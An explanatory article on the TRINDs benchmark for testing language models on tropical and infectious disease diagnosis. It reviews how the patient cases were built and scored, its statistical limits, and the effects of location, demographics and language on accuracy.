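# Mercy Asiedu's contextual evaluation of language models on tropical and infectious diseases (TRINDs)

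## What TRINDs is and the case for testing health AI in local context

TRINDs, short for tropical and infectious diseases, is a collection of more than 11,000 short, invented patient descriptions, each pointing to one disease. A Google team led by the research scientist Mercy Asiedu built it in 2024 with clinicians and public health researchers from several African countries. It is used to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT. The team gave the models a description, asked for the single most likely disease and counted how often the answer was right. They then removed or changed details to see how much a symptom, a home town or a habit such as fetching water from a stream contributed to a correct answer.

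The work appeared in several versions that differ in some details. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* appeared as a preprint in September 2024, and the team revised it in January 2025. Between those dates, they presented it at two workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, one on generative AI for health and the other on medical foundation models. Google also lists the work among its publications under a second title, as Tomašev, Ghate and colleagues (2024), *TRINDs*. On 30 April 2025, Asiedu described the work for a general audience in *Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (2025), on Google's research blog.

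The preprint covers Google's Gemini Ultra, a large general-purpose model, and MedLM Medium, a smaller one that Google had adapted to medicine. The blog post reports results for Gemini 1.5 instead, and gives the number of diseases as 50, not 52 as in the earlier versions. Newer models have superseded all three, so the accuracy figures are more dated than the study's design.

Asiedu is a biomedical engineer. Her Google Research profile, *Mercy Nyamewaa Asiedu*, lists a doctorate from Duke University on devices and algorithms for cervical cancer screening, then a fellowship at MIT in medical imaging and clinical text. Since 2023 she has published several papers on how AI for health might fail people in Africa, and TRINDs gives researchers a way to measure part of that risk.

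### The diseases and the benchmarks

The World Health Organization classes about twenty conditions as "neglected tropical diseases", including Guinea worm, sleeping sickness, trachoma and rabies. They mostly affect poor people in warm countries and have long received little research funding. TRINDs also covers infections outside that group, such as cholera, Ebola, HIV and avian influenza. According to Asiedu, tropical and infectious diseases affect 1.7 billion people, with women and children disproportionately affected.

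Many of these diseases begin with similar symptoms. Two of the study's examples, a man with sleeping sickness and a health worker with Ebola, both have fever, headache and aching muscles. Some of their symptoms differ, as he has started sleeping during the day and she is bleeding. The other differences are in their circumstances. He lives in Uíge province in Angola and keeps domestic animals, while she has a relative who was recently hospitalized with similar symptoms.

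A laboratory test would settle many such cases. But sub-Saharan Africa has the lowest rate of accredited, high-quality clinical laboratories (Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, *The Case for Globalizing Fairness*, 2024), and rural patients may have to travel to reach one. Until a result comes back, a clinician has to act on symptoms and on what the patient says about home and work.

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Researchers usually compare models by the share of questions each one answers correctly. The best-known medical benchmarks draw on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in that country. A high score is direct evidence of how well a model answers questions of that kind. Asiedu's argument is about the further inference that the model would also perform well elsewhere, such as in a clinic in Chad.

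### From a test for bias to a test of diagnosis

The patient descriptions go back to EquityMedQA, a collection of seven datasets with 4,619 examples in all. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, including Asiedu, released it with *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024). Its questions are adversarial, meaning they were written to draw out biased or harmful answers. Much of the collection is about American problems. One dataset has 300 questions on health disparities in the United States, and another covers six health topics chosen partly for their unequal effects across the American population. The original question set, then spelled TRINDS, was the part meant to test models on underserved places elsewhere. It has 106 questions built on 52 personas (invented patients), one for each disease.

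The sample persona in Pfohl and colleagues' paper is an 18-year-old woman with Guinea worm. She has a fever, nausea, diarrhoea, dizziness, an intensely itchy rash and a burning swelling on her leg. She lives around Sarh, in southern Chad, and regularly fetches water for her household from a stream. Dozens of illnesses could explain the fever and nausea. The swelling and the stream narrow the possibilities, because the worm comes out through the skin and people catch it by drinking water that contains infected water fleas.

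In one question written for this persona, a clinician describes her case and asks how to manage it. Physicians and health equity experts then rated the answers of Med-PaLM 2, an earlier medical model from Google, for several kinds of bias. The raters worked in the United States, Britain and India. Their rating forms had no separate item for whether the model had named the right disease. The bias ratings revealed little on the tropical questions, where raters comparing Med-PaLM 2 with its predecessor were more often indifferent between the two than on the other adversarial sets. The exception was accuracy across identity groups, where the equity experts favoured the newer model unusually often.

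Pfohl and colleagues described the tropical set as a step towards global coverage, and asked for evaluations grounded in the places outside the West where people use these models, with raters equipped to judge them. Asiedu's team took up part of that request. They kept the personas, used a language model to generate more from them, and replaced the open question about care with one that asks only for the disease. Answers can be checked against a label, so thousands can be scored without a panel of raters. Unlike the original questions, the new test doesn't cover treatment or prevention, which patients would presumably care about at least as much as diagnosis.

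### Why a US exam score might not carry over

The argument for a separate test starts with the origin of medical data. Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2023), in *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning*, point out that most of the large open datasets used in machine learning for health come from outside Africa. Most African patient records are still on paper, and the open data from Africa are largely surveys. Africa has great genetic diversity but supplies about 1% of the material in databases of genes, proteins and similar molecular data.

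These facts bear most directly on older kinds of medical AI, which learn from scans and patient records. They apply less directly to language models, which learn from enormous quantities of general text, and outsiders cannot inspect how much of Gemini's training text concerned yaws or sleeping sickness. The TRINDs preprint says only that the global south "may have less representation". Yet these diseases may be well represented in some kinds of text, since the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publish detailed English-language pages on them, and the team drew its symptoms from such sources. A model could have been trained on plenty of textbook prose about Guinea worm but almost nothing from the clinics that treat it.

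Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift when the cases on which people test or use a model differ from those it learned from. Asiedu and colleagues distinguish three forms in their 2023 paper. In a demographic shift, the mix of people changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a skin disease looks different on dark skin, or when patients arrive at a later stage of illness because nobody screened them earlier. In a label shift, the outcomes become more or less common, and their example is diseases specific to Africa that are undersampled in Western training data. TRINDs mainly tests for label shift.

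Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why label shift matters for diagnosis. If a disease produces the same symptoms everywhere, then

P(disease | symptoms, place) ∝ P(symptoms | disease) × P(disease | place)

The left side is the probability of a disease given what the patient reports and where the patient lives. The first factor on the right is how often the disease causes those symptoms, which textbooks teach and which this assumption treats as the same in Boston and in Uíge. The second factor is how common the disease is locally, which can differ greatly between regions. When two diseases cause a set of symptoms equally often, the first factor cancels out and the better guess is whichever disease is more common nearby. A model whose answers reflect American frequencies would therefore give wrong answers in Angola even if it had every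 symptom right. Risk factors enter the formula in the same way as place. For example, drinking from a stream raises the probability of Guinea worm before anyone examines the patient.

A Georgia Tech report on AfriMed-QA, a later African benchmark on which Asiedu was senior author, includes an example of this error. Co-author Tobi Olatunji recalled that many of the models they tested on the signs of sickle-cell disease focused on causes more likely in the United States and ranked sickle-cell too low. His account is anecdotal and gives no numbers, but it matches the error the formula predicts.

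Because the right answer depends on place, testing for it differs from ordinary testing for bias. A common check is to change a patient's race or gender and see whether the answer stays the same. Pfohl and colleagues saw that this would not do for every detail. Their scoring form for paired questions first asks whether the ideal answer *should* change. A standard calculation of kidney function should come out the same for patients of different races, whereas moving a patient to another country can change the most likely diagnosis, and a model that gave the same answer in both places would then be at fault. (Place can mislead too, since a patient in San Francisco may have just come home from Angola.)

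Asiedu concludes from this that models meant for regions where these diseases are common need tests built around those diseases and circumstances. Benchmarks that reflect care in poorer health systems are still scarce, according to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026), a study of questions from community health workers in Rwanda.

The same reasoning limits what TRINDs can show. Asiedu and colleagues warned in 2023 that a system that works in one African country may not work in the next, and TRINDs combines some fifty diseases from many countries into one set. It can show whether a model's answers respond to local detail. But testing whether the model is fit for the clinic in Sarh would require a test based on the mix of illnesses that staff there see in a normal week.

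### Fairness outside the West

Asiedu's two papers on fairness give the broader reason for testing health AI in local context. The 2023 paper, a conceptual review with no experiment, starts from the observation that the popular mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm grew out of American anti-discrimination law, with race and gender as the usual protected categories. It then examines which categories would matter in Africa.

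The paper proposes three factors that set Africa apart from the West. Colonial history shaped who holds power over research and data. National income affects which scanners and record systems a country can afford, and it lets outside funders influence which diseases are studied. Country of origin matters because health policy, language and resources differ between countries. The paper also finds that some more familiar categories work differently in Africa. Most Africans identify by nationality or ethnic group rather than by race, so a model that performs equally well across American racial groups may still fail some groups in a country with dozens of ethnicities.

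Asiedu and colleagues followed this in 2024 with a survey of 672 members of the public in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda, and 57 experts in health, policy and machine learning. They also interviewed 28 of the experts at length. For each proposed category, between 52% and 90% of the experts thought it likely or extremely likely to make AI perform differently for Africans. Fewer members of the public expected a difference for themselves, from 18% to 36% depending on the category. Colonial history was the category they most often expected to make an AI tool work worse for them. Of the 28 interviewed experts, 16 said colonialism affects AI in health and 10 said it does not. Among the public, 9% saw a definite link, 36% a possible one and 55% none.

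The gap between the two groups may come partly from the method, since only an interviewer can press for a considered answer. The survey also included only people with a high school diploma, good English and some familiarity with AI, which excluded many of those the authors consider most at risk. *Nteasee* (2024), a companion study funded by Google and written by its current and former staff, found a similar divide. The public reported high trust in AI for health along with moderate concern, while mistrust was a major theme among the experts.

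Surveys of this kind record what people expect of AI but cannot establish how a model behaves. The 2023 paper named measuring actual models as the next task, and TRINDs does some of this by varying the race, gender and location in a patient description. Of the three concerns particular to Africa, only country can appear in such a description, as a place name. Colonial history and national income affect much earlier stages, such as which diseases attract research and which hospitals can keep digital records, and changing the words of a prompt does not measure those effects.

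## Writing the patient cases and scoring the answers

Every prompt in TRINDs is based on one of 52 personas, which Pfohl and colleagues wrote for the original question set. They compiled a list of tropical diseases from the World Health Organization, the Pan American Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control, and noted each disease's general and specific symptoms and the regions where it is common. They added local risk factors, such as eating raw food from a vendor or sleeping without a mosquito net, and then invented a patient who fitted the description.

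The study's running example is the 28-year-old man from Uíge with sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies. His fever, severe headaches, irritability, fatigue and aches count as general symptoms, and his rash, confusion and daytime sleeping count as specific ones. His domestic animals are his only risk factor.

Because each kind of information has its own phrase, Asiedu's team could later delete one and leave the rest intact. The drawback is that nearly everything in the description points to the label. Patients in a clinic also mention things unrelated to their illness, forget relevant details, and sometimes have two infections at once.

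Clinicians reviewed the personas and their disease labels for accuracy, though the team does not report how many took part or how often they disagreed. At least one detail of the running example, the livestock, is debatable. Livestock are an important reservoir for the East African form of sleeping sickness, but Angola has the western form. Tsetse flies carry that form mainly from person to person, so a tsetse bite would have been a better clue.

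### Eleven thousand prompts from 52 personas

The simplest variants delete or swap a phrase. One version of the Uíge case lists only the patient's symptoms, another adds his province but leaves out his animals, and a third places him in San Francisco. Others state his race or change his gender. A French-speaking researcher translated all 52 personas and their diagnoses by hand. For the multiple-choice version, a language model supplied the wrong answers. The alternatives for the Uíge patient are yellow fever, cholera, malaria and "none of the above". That question is easy because cholera mainly causes severe diarrhoea and the correct answer, "sleeping sickness", nearly repeats one of his symptoms.

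A language model wrote most of the remaining prompts, including "consumer" versions in which patients describe themselves in the first person. The counts in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* add up as follows.

| Set of prompts | Difference from the seed persona | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Seed set | None | 52 |
| Context combinations | Some symptoms or context left out | 468 |
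| Location | San Francisco as the patient's home | 52 |
| Race | Asian, Black or White | 159 |
| Gender | Male, female or non-binary | 159 |
| French | Translation | 52 |
| Multiple choice | Five options; some questions use expanded personas | 153 |
| Demographic expansions | New person and place | 2,635 |
| Semantic expansions | New person, place, wording and symptoms | 2,651 |
| Consumer, seed set | First person | 52 |
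| Consumer, demographic | First person, new person and place | 2,635 |
| Consumer, semantic | First person, with all the semantic changes | 2,651 |
| **Total** | | **11,719** |

Some of these numbers do not match the team's description. The team reports 16 context subsets, but 468 is nine times 52. The printed examples may explain the difference. They show ten combinations of context and six San Francisco versions, one for each combination that includes a place, which makes 16. One of the ten combinations is the full persona, which is already in the seed set, so nine remain. But six San Francisco versions would mean 312 San Francisco prompts, and the total includes only 52.

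The race and gender sets have 159 prompts each, which is three times 53. The demographic expansions also exceed the 2,600 that 50 variants of 52 personas would give, even though the team's filters could only remove cases. A seed set of 53 would fit both figures. The discrepancies are too small to affect the results much, but they would make the set harder to rebuild.

### Patients written by a language model

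A language model wrote all or part of about 92% of the prompts. To make a demographic expansion, the team first told the model to invent a person by picking a region where the disease is highly prevalent, choosing a town there, and drawing on lists of age groups, genders, sexual orientations, income levels and disabilities. In a second prompt, the team had it rewrite the persona around this person. In one result, the Uíge patient becomes an 18-year-old woman on Idjwi, an island in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with the same symptoms and animals.

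For a semantic expansion, the model also replaced the symptoms with other common symptoms of the same disease, and sometimes changed the patient's background. One sleeping sickness case describes a 38-year-old South African whose daytime sleepiness interferes with his work on the family farm. He has blurred vision, swollen lymph nodes and a slightly stiff neck, none of which the Uíge patient had.

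A model then judged whether such a person could plausibly exist and, in a separate check, whether the symptoms matched the disease. The team discarded cases that failed. Neither check covers whether the disease occurs where the patient lives. The South African farmer is labelled as having sleeping sickness, but people do not catch it in KwaZulu-Natal, where he lives. South African hospitals see it in travellers returning from further north, and his description mentions no journey. A model that took his location into account could reasonably give a different diagnosis, and would lose the point for it.

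Two of the other three printed expansions have smaller faults. A girl with "awful headaches" writes from Owando, a town in the Republic of Congo that the model wrongly places in Sangha. Her message also omits confusion, one of the original patient's specific symptoms. A man who went on holiday to the Democratic Republic of Congo three weeks ago is already extremely sleepy, although the form of the disease found there usually takes months or years to reach that stage. Four examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and the team describes no systematic human review of the rest.

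Pfohl and colleagues had used the same technique elsewhere in EquityMedQA, where they also removed some irrelevant questions by hand. They found that model-written questions generally drew out less bias than handwritten ones. Semantic expansions may also be too easy because the model supplies the symptoms from its own knowledge, so a case contains only what that model already associates with the disease. If the model under test is the same or closely related, the cases test it on associations it already has. Asiedu's team does not name the model that wrote the cases.

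The expansions also look like more evidence than they are. A model that cannot recognise sleeping sickness will probably fail on most of the fifty or so variants of that persona. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering with a standard formula:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number made from each persona, and ρ measures how closely the results for one persona's variants are correlated, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. The 2,635 demographic expansions come to about 51 per persona. They would be equivalent to about 100 independent cases if ρ were 0.5, and to 52 if it were 1. Asiedu's team does not report ρ. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals do not account for this kind of correlation.

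*Aletheia* (2026), which describes an offline diagnostic system for East Africa, has a more serious version of this problem. Its developers generated 18,000 cases from 50 handwritten templates, then trained the system on most of their data and tested it on the rest. They call this the main threat to the validity of their accuracy results, because the system could do well by learning the templates. Asiedu's team did not train Gemini Ultra or MedLM on the personas, so TRINDs avoids the problem except in the prompt.

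### A test case inside the prompt

Each question came after fixed instructions to act as an expert in tropical and infectious diseases and give only the most likely diagnosis, without elaboration. Two solved examples showed the answer format. A single diagnosis is easy to score, but a model gets no credit if it would have ranked the right disease second. Clinicians usually keep several possibilities in mind and order tests to distinguish them.

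The first solved example repeats the Uíge patient's case word for word, followed by the answer "Sleeping sickness". That case is also one of the 52 test cases, so the model only had to copy the answer. The second example, the health worker with Ebola, fits the same template, but the team does not state whether it belongs to the seed set.

The effect on the headline score is small. Gemini Ultra answered 32 of the 52 seed cases correctly, or 61.5%. Excluding the case whose answer it was given, the score would be 31 out of 51, or 60.8%. If both examples are test cases, excluding both would make it 30 out of 50, or 60%. At most, if the model would have missed both without help, the examples added just under four percentage points.

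The overlap also affects the other sets. The demographic expansions of the Uíge patient's case largely repeat his symptoms, and each cut-down version came just after the full version and its answer in the model's input. The model would therefore tend to diagnose him correctly whatever the team deleted, which slightly hides the effect of context. Two solved examples from outside the test set would have avoided this.

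The team asked each model every question five times, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. Repetition measures that randomness but does little about the uncertainty from having only 52 cases. If we treat the personas as a sample of all the cases the team could have written, a score of 61.5% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points.

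### The automated rater

A model might identify a disease correctly but use a different name from the label in TRINDs, such as "Tapeworm" for "Taeniasis/cysticercosis". The team therefore had a language model judge whether the two names were similar in structure or meaning, and counted answers that were, including "Tapeworm", as correct.

This rule can be too generous. Taeniasis is an infection of the gut with an adult tapeworm, while cysticercosis is larval cysts in muscle or the brain, and the two need different treatment. Similarity of structure is an even riskier criterion, because the names hepatitis A and hepatitis E differ by one letter. The rater evidently distinguished those two at least some of the time, because the team lists hepatitis A as a common wrong answer for hepatitis E. The team reviewed a subset of the ratings by hand and refined the process, but does not report the size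 of the subset or a rate of agreement. They also don't mention a separate check of the ratings in French.

Later work suggests that a model judge can handle a task this narrow. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to extract diagnoses from answers and to find where a given diagnosis ranked in a list, among other tasks. A clinician checked the judge's work, and its precision was at least 0.95 on each task, so at most one in twenty of its positive findings was wrong.

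Rating the quality of medical advice is much harder. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with six clinicians from a district hospital in Rwanda. The questions came from community health workers, and each was answered by several models and a local clinician. The clinicians and model judges scored these answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then met to settle any difference of more than one point. A model judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

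Claude 4.1 Opus did best, agreeing with the Rwandan clinicians on four of the eleven criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 too harsh on eight. The best weighted panel of judges reached five. None of the models recognised demographic bias, and nearly all gave every answer a perfect mark for it, though the clinicians had found fault with some. When the material was in Kinyarwanda, the scores of three of the five judges moved clearly further from the clinicians' scores, while one judge's moved closer. Model judges are attractive because they are cheap, with even the most expensive costing about 12 cents per answer, against $9.17 for a clinician.

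The clinicians' judgments are also an imperfect standard. All six were general practitioners with three to five years of experience, and they favoured human-written answers more strongly than the model judges favoured answers from their own model family. Williams and colleagues accept that when a model disagrees with the clinicians, the model may sometimes be right.

They also suggest that the form of the question put to the judge matters. In HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, the judge decides whether an answer meets specific criteria that doctors wrote for that case, and GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria assessed. Deciding whether "Tapeworm" names the same disease as the label is more like that task than like scoring an answer out of five for how well it accounts for local conditions.

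Newer models still differ from experts on broad judgements. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model judges generally agreed with specialists on which AI tool was best but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. However, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely by task, scoring instructions and model.

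The rater is therefore probably a minor source of error in the TRINDs scores. The team suggests extending the test to treatment in future work. That would make the rater a bigger source of error, because an answer about treatment can be partly right or call for supplies a clinic doesn't have.

### Expert opinion of the data, and access to it

Seven experts in tropical disease and public health answered the 52 seed questions and the 153 multiple-choice questions, then rated the data. They generally gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness, timeliness, range of diseases, and geographic and demographic diversity. They gave low scores for variety of question style, and several complained of repetition, as one would expect from a single template. They asked for more specific symptoms, mentions of over-the-counter medicines, better model-written questions, patient images, and differential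 diagnoses (lists of diseases that could explain a case).

The team found the panel through its own professional networks. In the blog post, Asiedu thanks six "external experts" by name, all co-authors of the preprint. The team does not state whether these six were on the panel. If they were, some of the high marks came from people rating their own project.

One expert questioned the inclusion of smallpox, which vaccination eradicated more than 40 years ago, but noted a possible link to the mpox epidemic. It is unclear whether smallpox was the correct answer to a question or only one of the wrong options. If it was the correct answer, the question would defeat the purpose of the test. Because smallpox no longer occurs, a model that used context should choose mpox or chickenpox for almost any patient with a smallpox-like rash.

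Pfohl and colleagues published the original question set in March 2024 and later added the answers and bias ratings from their own study. Asiedu's team did not release the expanded dataset or the code. They printed sample prompts and examples of each kind of variant, and on request they offer TRINDs-LM, a research tool for trying different symptoms and contexts on Gemini. Another group could rebuild the seed set and the simpler variants from this material, although newer models may have been trained on the public questions. The model-written patients would differ each time they were generated, and outsiders cannot count how many of the originals share the South African farmer's fault.

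## Varying the context and reading the change in accuracy

With the full persona in the prompt, Gemini Ultra named the right disease 61.5% of the time and MedLM Medium 47.9%. Asiedu's team attributes the difference mainly to model size but also suggests that Google may have tuned MedLM too closely to particular datasets. The team reports the context experiments only for Gemini.

In one of these experiments, Asiedu's team deleted parts of each persona and asked the models again. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* gives exact scores for four of the ten combinations in its text and shows the rest in a chart.

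| What the prompt contained | Gemini's accuracy | Equivalent in 52 cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| All symptoms, location, risk factors | Highest (chart only) | More than 32 |
| Full persona | 61.5% | 32 |
| All symptoms | 46.8% | 24 |
| All symptoms, age and gender | 44.9% | 23 |
| General symptoms, location, risk factors, age and gender | 44.5% | 23 |

Adding location and risk factors to the symptoms raised accuracy by at least about 15 percentage points. But this context could not make up for missing symptoms. Without the specific symptoms, Gemini scored 17 points lower than with the full persona, even though the prompt still included location and risk factors. Leaving out the general symptoms presumably lowered accuracy less, since the team does not list that combination among the worst.

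Every combination included some symptoms, so the experiment cannot show how often Gemini would have guessed the disease from place and risk factor alone. That would be useful to know, because the people who wrote the personas chose both details to fit the disease.

The results don't support the team's claim in the abstract that demographics and gender are among the kinds of context that help. Adding age and gender to the symptoms took accuracy from 46.8% to 44.9%, and the best combination left them out, though both differences are probably due to chance. Later in the paper, the team concludes instead that leaving out age and gender may protect privacy without making the diagnosis less accurate. That may be true on average, but age could still matter a good deal for a few of the fifty or so diseases.

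### What 52 cases can establish

The 13-point margin on the 61.5% score is about twice the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score *p* on *n* independent questions, and gives a 95% interval of 48% to 75%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses simulated data to show that such intervals tend to be too narrow on small tests, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval is 48% to 74% for the full persona and 33% to 59% for symptoms alone.

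Because of the five runs, it is tempting to count 260 answers, which would shrink the margin to 6 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this is wrong. Repeated answers to one question are no more independent than variants of one persona. With *K* runs of each question, the variance of the overall score is

Var(score) = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

V_between is how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and V_within is how much its answers to the same question vary. More runs reduce only the error from V_within. If difficulty is spread evenly from questions the model never gets right to ones it always does, as in Miller's worked example, running 52 questions five times would reduce the margin of error from about 14 points to 9, and more runs could not bring it below about 8.

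The percentages are also evidence that the seed set had 53 cases rather than 52. A score of 46.8% matches 124 correct answers out of 265 (five runs of 53 cases), but no whole number out of 260 (five runs of 52) rounds to it. The other scores also fit 265. The extra case makes no practical difference to the margins.

The overlap between the intervals for the full persona and for symptoms alone doesn't settle whether context helped, because Gemini was tested on the same patients both times. Miller recommends comparing such results question by question. Gemini got about eight more cases right with the full persona, but the team does not report how many answers changed in each direction. If eight changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If twelve changed for the better and four for the worse, it would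 do so about 8% of the time.

Asiedu describes the full persona's advantage over symptoms alone as statistically significant, but the paper refers to the five runs as the "outcomes" for statistical analysis. If the team compared the five overall scores, a significant result means that the difference would probably recur with these patients, but it doesn't show what would happen with new ones. A real effect is likely because the gain is large and agrees with medical common sense, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 15 points.

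### Moving the patient to San Francisco

The team next replaced each patient's home with San Francisco, where the disease was less likely, and kept the original label as the correct answer. Accuracy fell in every combination that included a location. It fell least when the prompt also contained all the symptoms and the risk factors.

A lower score here may be a sign of correct reasoning. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of one disease over another after seeing the symptoms equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times as likely the symptoms are with the first disease as with the second. To use invented numbers, suppose the symptoms of the man from Uíge are ten times as likely with sleeping sickness as with some other brain infection. Suppose also that clinics in Uíge see one case of sleeping sickness for every two of the other infection, while in San Francisco the ratio is one to 10,000.

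Uíge: 10 × 1/2 = 5, or a probability of 83%

San Francisco: 10 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000, or a probability of 0.1%

A doctor in San Francisco who knew only what was in the prompt should therefore give a different answer, which would count as wrong on TRINDs. Very distinctive evidence can outweigh even odds like these. If a bite and a fear of water fitted rabies 100,000 times better than the alternative, the odds in San Francisco would be ten to one in favour of rabies. Consistent with this, the team found that extra context reduced the effect of the move, and Asiedu names rabies as a disease that Gemini still tended to recognise.

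Pfohl and colleagues based two of the eight templates for their handwritten question pairs on the tropical personas. Their scoring form allows for changes to a question that should alter the ideal answer, but they found such changes hard to interpret even with human raters. When raters thought the ideal answers should differ, the similarity of the model's answers had no clear relation to how often raters saw bias.

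Moving the patients to San Francisco should change the correct answer for only some of the prompts. HIV and tuberculosis occur in the city, so those diagnoses should often stay the same, but sleeping sickness should no longer be the answer. To score the prompts properly, clinicians would have to decide the most likely diagnosis for each patient in San Francisco. Without those diagnoses, the fall in accuracy shows only that Gemini's answers depend on location, and a model that ignored location entirely would have looked more robust.

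A model's sensitivity to place does not prove that it has learned where diseases occur. In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) took health data on people in Bangladesh and changed only the country in the prompt. They tested two small open models on 156 people whom both had classified correctly for kidney disease when the prompt said Bangladesh. Qwen3 8B identified all 65 people with the disease when the country was Bangladesh, but only 50 when it was Norway or Iceland. It also missed at least ten when the country was Tonga, where the disease is relatively common. Mistral 7B's answers hardly changed, except that it wrongly classified 20 healthy people as ill when the country was the United Arab Emirates. Because Munira and Kabir included only people both models had classified correctly, every change counted as an error, which exaggerates the harm. But the changes did not follow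 the real prevalence of kidney disease.

Testing with only one replacement city can't separate that kind of erratic response from sound reasoning. A better test would move each patient to several places, including some where the disease is common, some where it is occasional and some where it is absent, and check whether the diagnoses change accordingly.

### Locations that nobody stated

Based on the swap, Asiedu's team warns that software that automatically detects a user's location could discount malaria in someone who has just come back from a trip.

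A model may also infer a location from the language of the prompt. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times each. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and none of the Hindi or Japanese runs, though it rated the symptoms about equally severe in all six languages. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate to 73% in Hindi and 47% in Japanese. When the English prompt placed the patient in Mumbai, the rate fell to zero. The model's stated reasons never mentioned location.

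Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical habits. This seems partly right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the rate still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when every prompt stated the United States. The experiment also covers only one set of symptoms and one model, and has no agreed right answer. Wong's advice, to state the patient's location or have the system ask for it, takes so little effort that it is worth following anyway. For tropical diseases, the system should also ask about recent travel.

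In one case from *MedQA-MM* (2026), such a guess changed the diagnosis. GPT-5.4-mini correctly attributed a patient's liver cyst to echinococcosis, a tapeworm infection. When the researchers added that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter, the model switched to amoebic abscess and gave the patient's language as a reason. The researchers had not mentioned travel or country of origin, and echinococcosis is also common in parts of South America. This is only one example, but a hospital might well write a similar sentence in a patient's notes.

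### Race and gender

Gemini's accuracy did not differ significantly when the team stated that a patient was Asian, Black or White, or made the patient male, female or non-binary. Scores were slightly higher for White patients, and slightly higher in all three gender versions than in the original. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the gender result than a real effect, because the original patients already had a gender, and the male and female versions could both raise accuracy only if it helped to change men to women and also to change women to men.

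A test this small could miss a substantial bias. Suppose that after the patient's gender was changed, Gemini missed five diagnoses it had previously got right and corrected none of its earlier mistakes. Its accuracy would fall by nearly ten percentage points, but a standard significance test on the 52 pairs would not reach the usual threshold. The overall score could also obscure differences that cancel out, if a model did worse for women with one disease and better for women with another. And the test checks only whether the model names the right disease, while bias could also affect how urgently it tells a patient to seek care.

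A Brazilian study of two tropical diseases had even fewer cases. In *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy*, da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues (2026) varied the gender of the doctor they told the model to imitate, rather than the patient's gender. In mid-2024, they gave four models real records in Portuguese, 12 of Chagas disease and 12 of visceral leishmaniasis, and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. The female wording did as well or better in every comparison, by up to 16.7 points, but that is only two patients, and no difference was significant. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out a small effect. Their clearest result was that Meditron-70B, a model adapted to medicine, included the right disease in at most a quarter of cases, while ChatGPT-4o did so in at least 83%. MedLM, another medical model, also did worse than a general model on TRINDs.

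### French, African languages and everyday wording

On the French translations, Gemini's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 46.0%, a loss of about eight cases, which the team reports as significant. MedLM's accuracy fell from 47.9% to 46.0%, and the paper also gives 46.0% for MedLM on the consumer prompts. The three identical scores could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

Newer models probably do better in French. In *CURE-Med* (2026), proprietary models answered medical questions with consistently high accuracy in French and Spanish. They did much worse in Yoruba, and in Hausa they often switched to another language even when their reasoning was sound. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 models in 12 languages. On tests originally written in English, scores were still significantly lower in most other languages than in English, and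 nearly every model had pronounced gaps in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

The gap now depends heavily on which model a clinic can use. *HealMed* (2026) covers nine languages, though not French. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in languages with more digital text. Across all 14 models, scores averaged 15 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 29 points lower in Zulu. Open models that a hospital can run on its own computers did worse, which matters where the internet is unreliable or patient data must stay on site. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), evaluators judged 5% of such models' answers harmful in English and 38% in Hausa. The one frontier model in the comparison gave no harmful answers in either language.

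Some of Gemini's loss in French could come from the wording of the translation, which a single researcher did by hand, rather than from the model's command of French. In *HealMed*, the models' scores shifted by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down, when medical experts corrected the machine translations.

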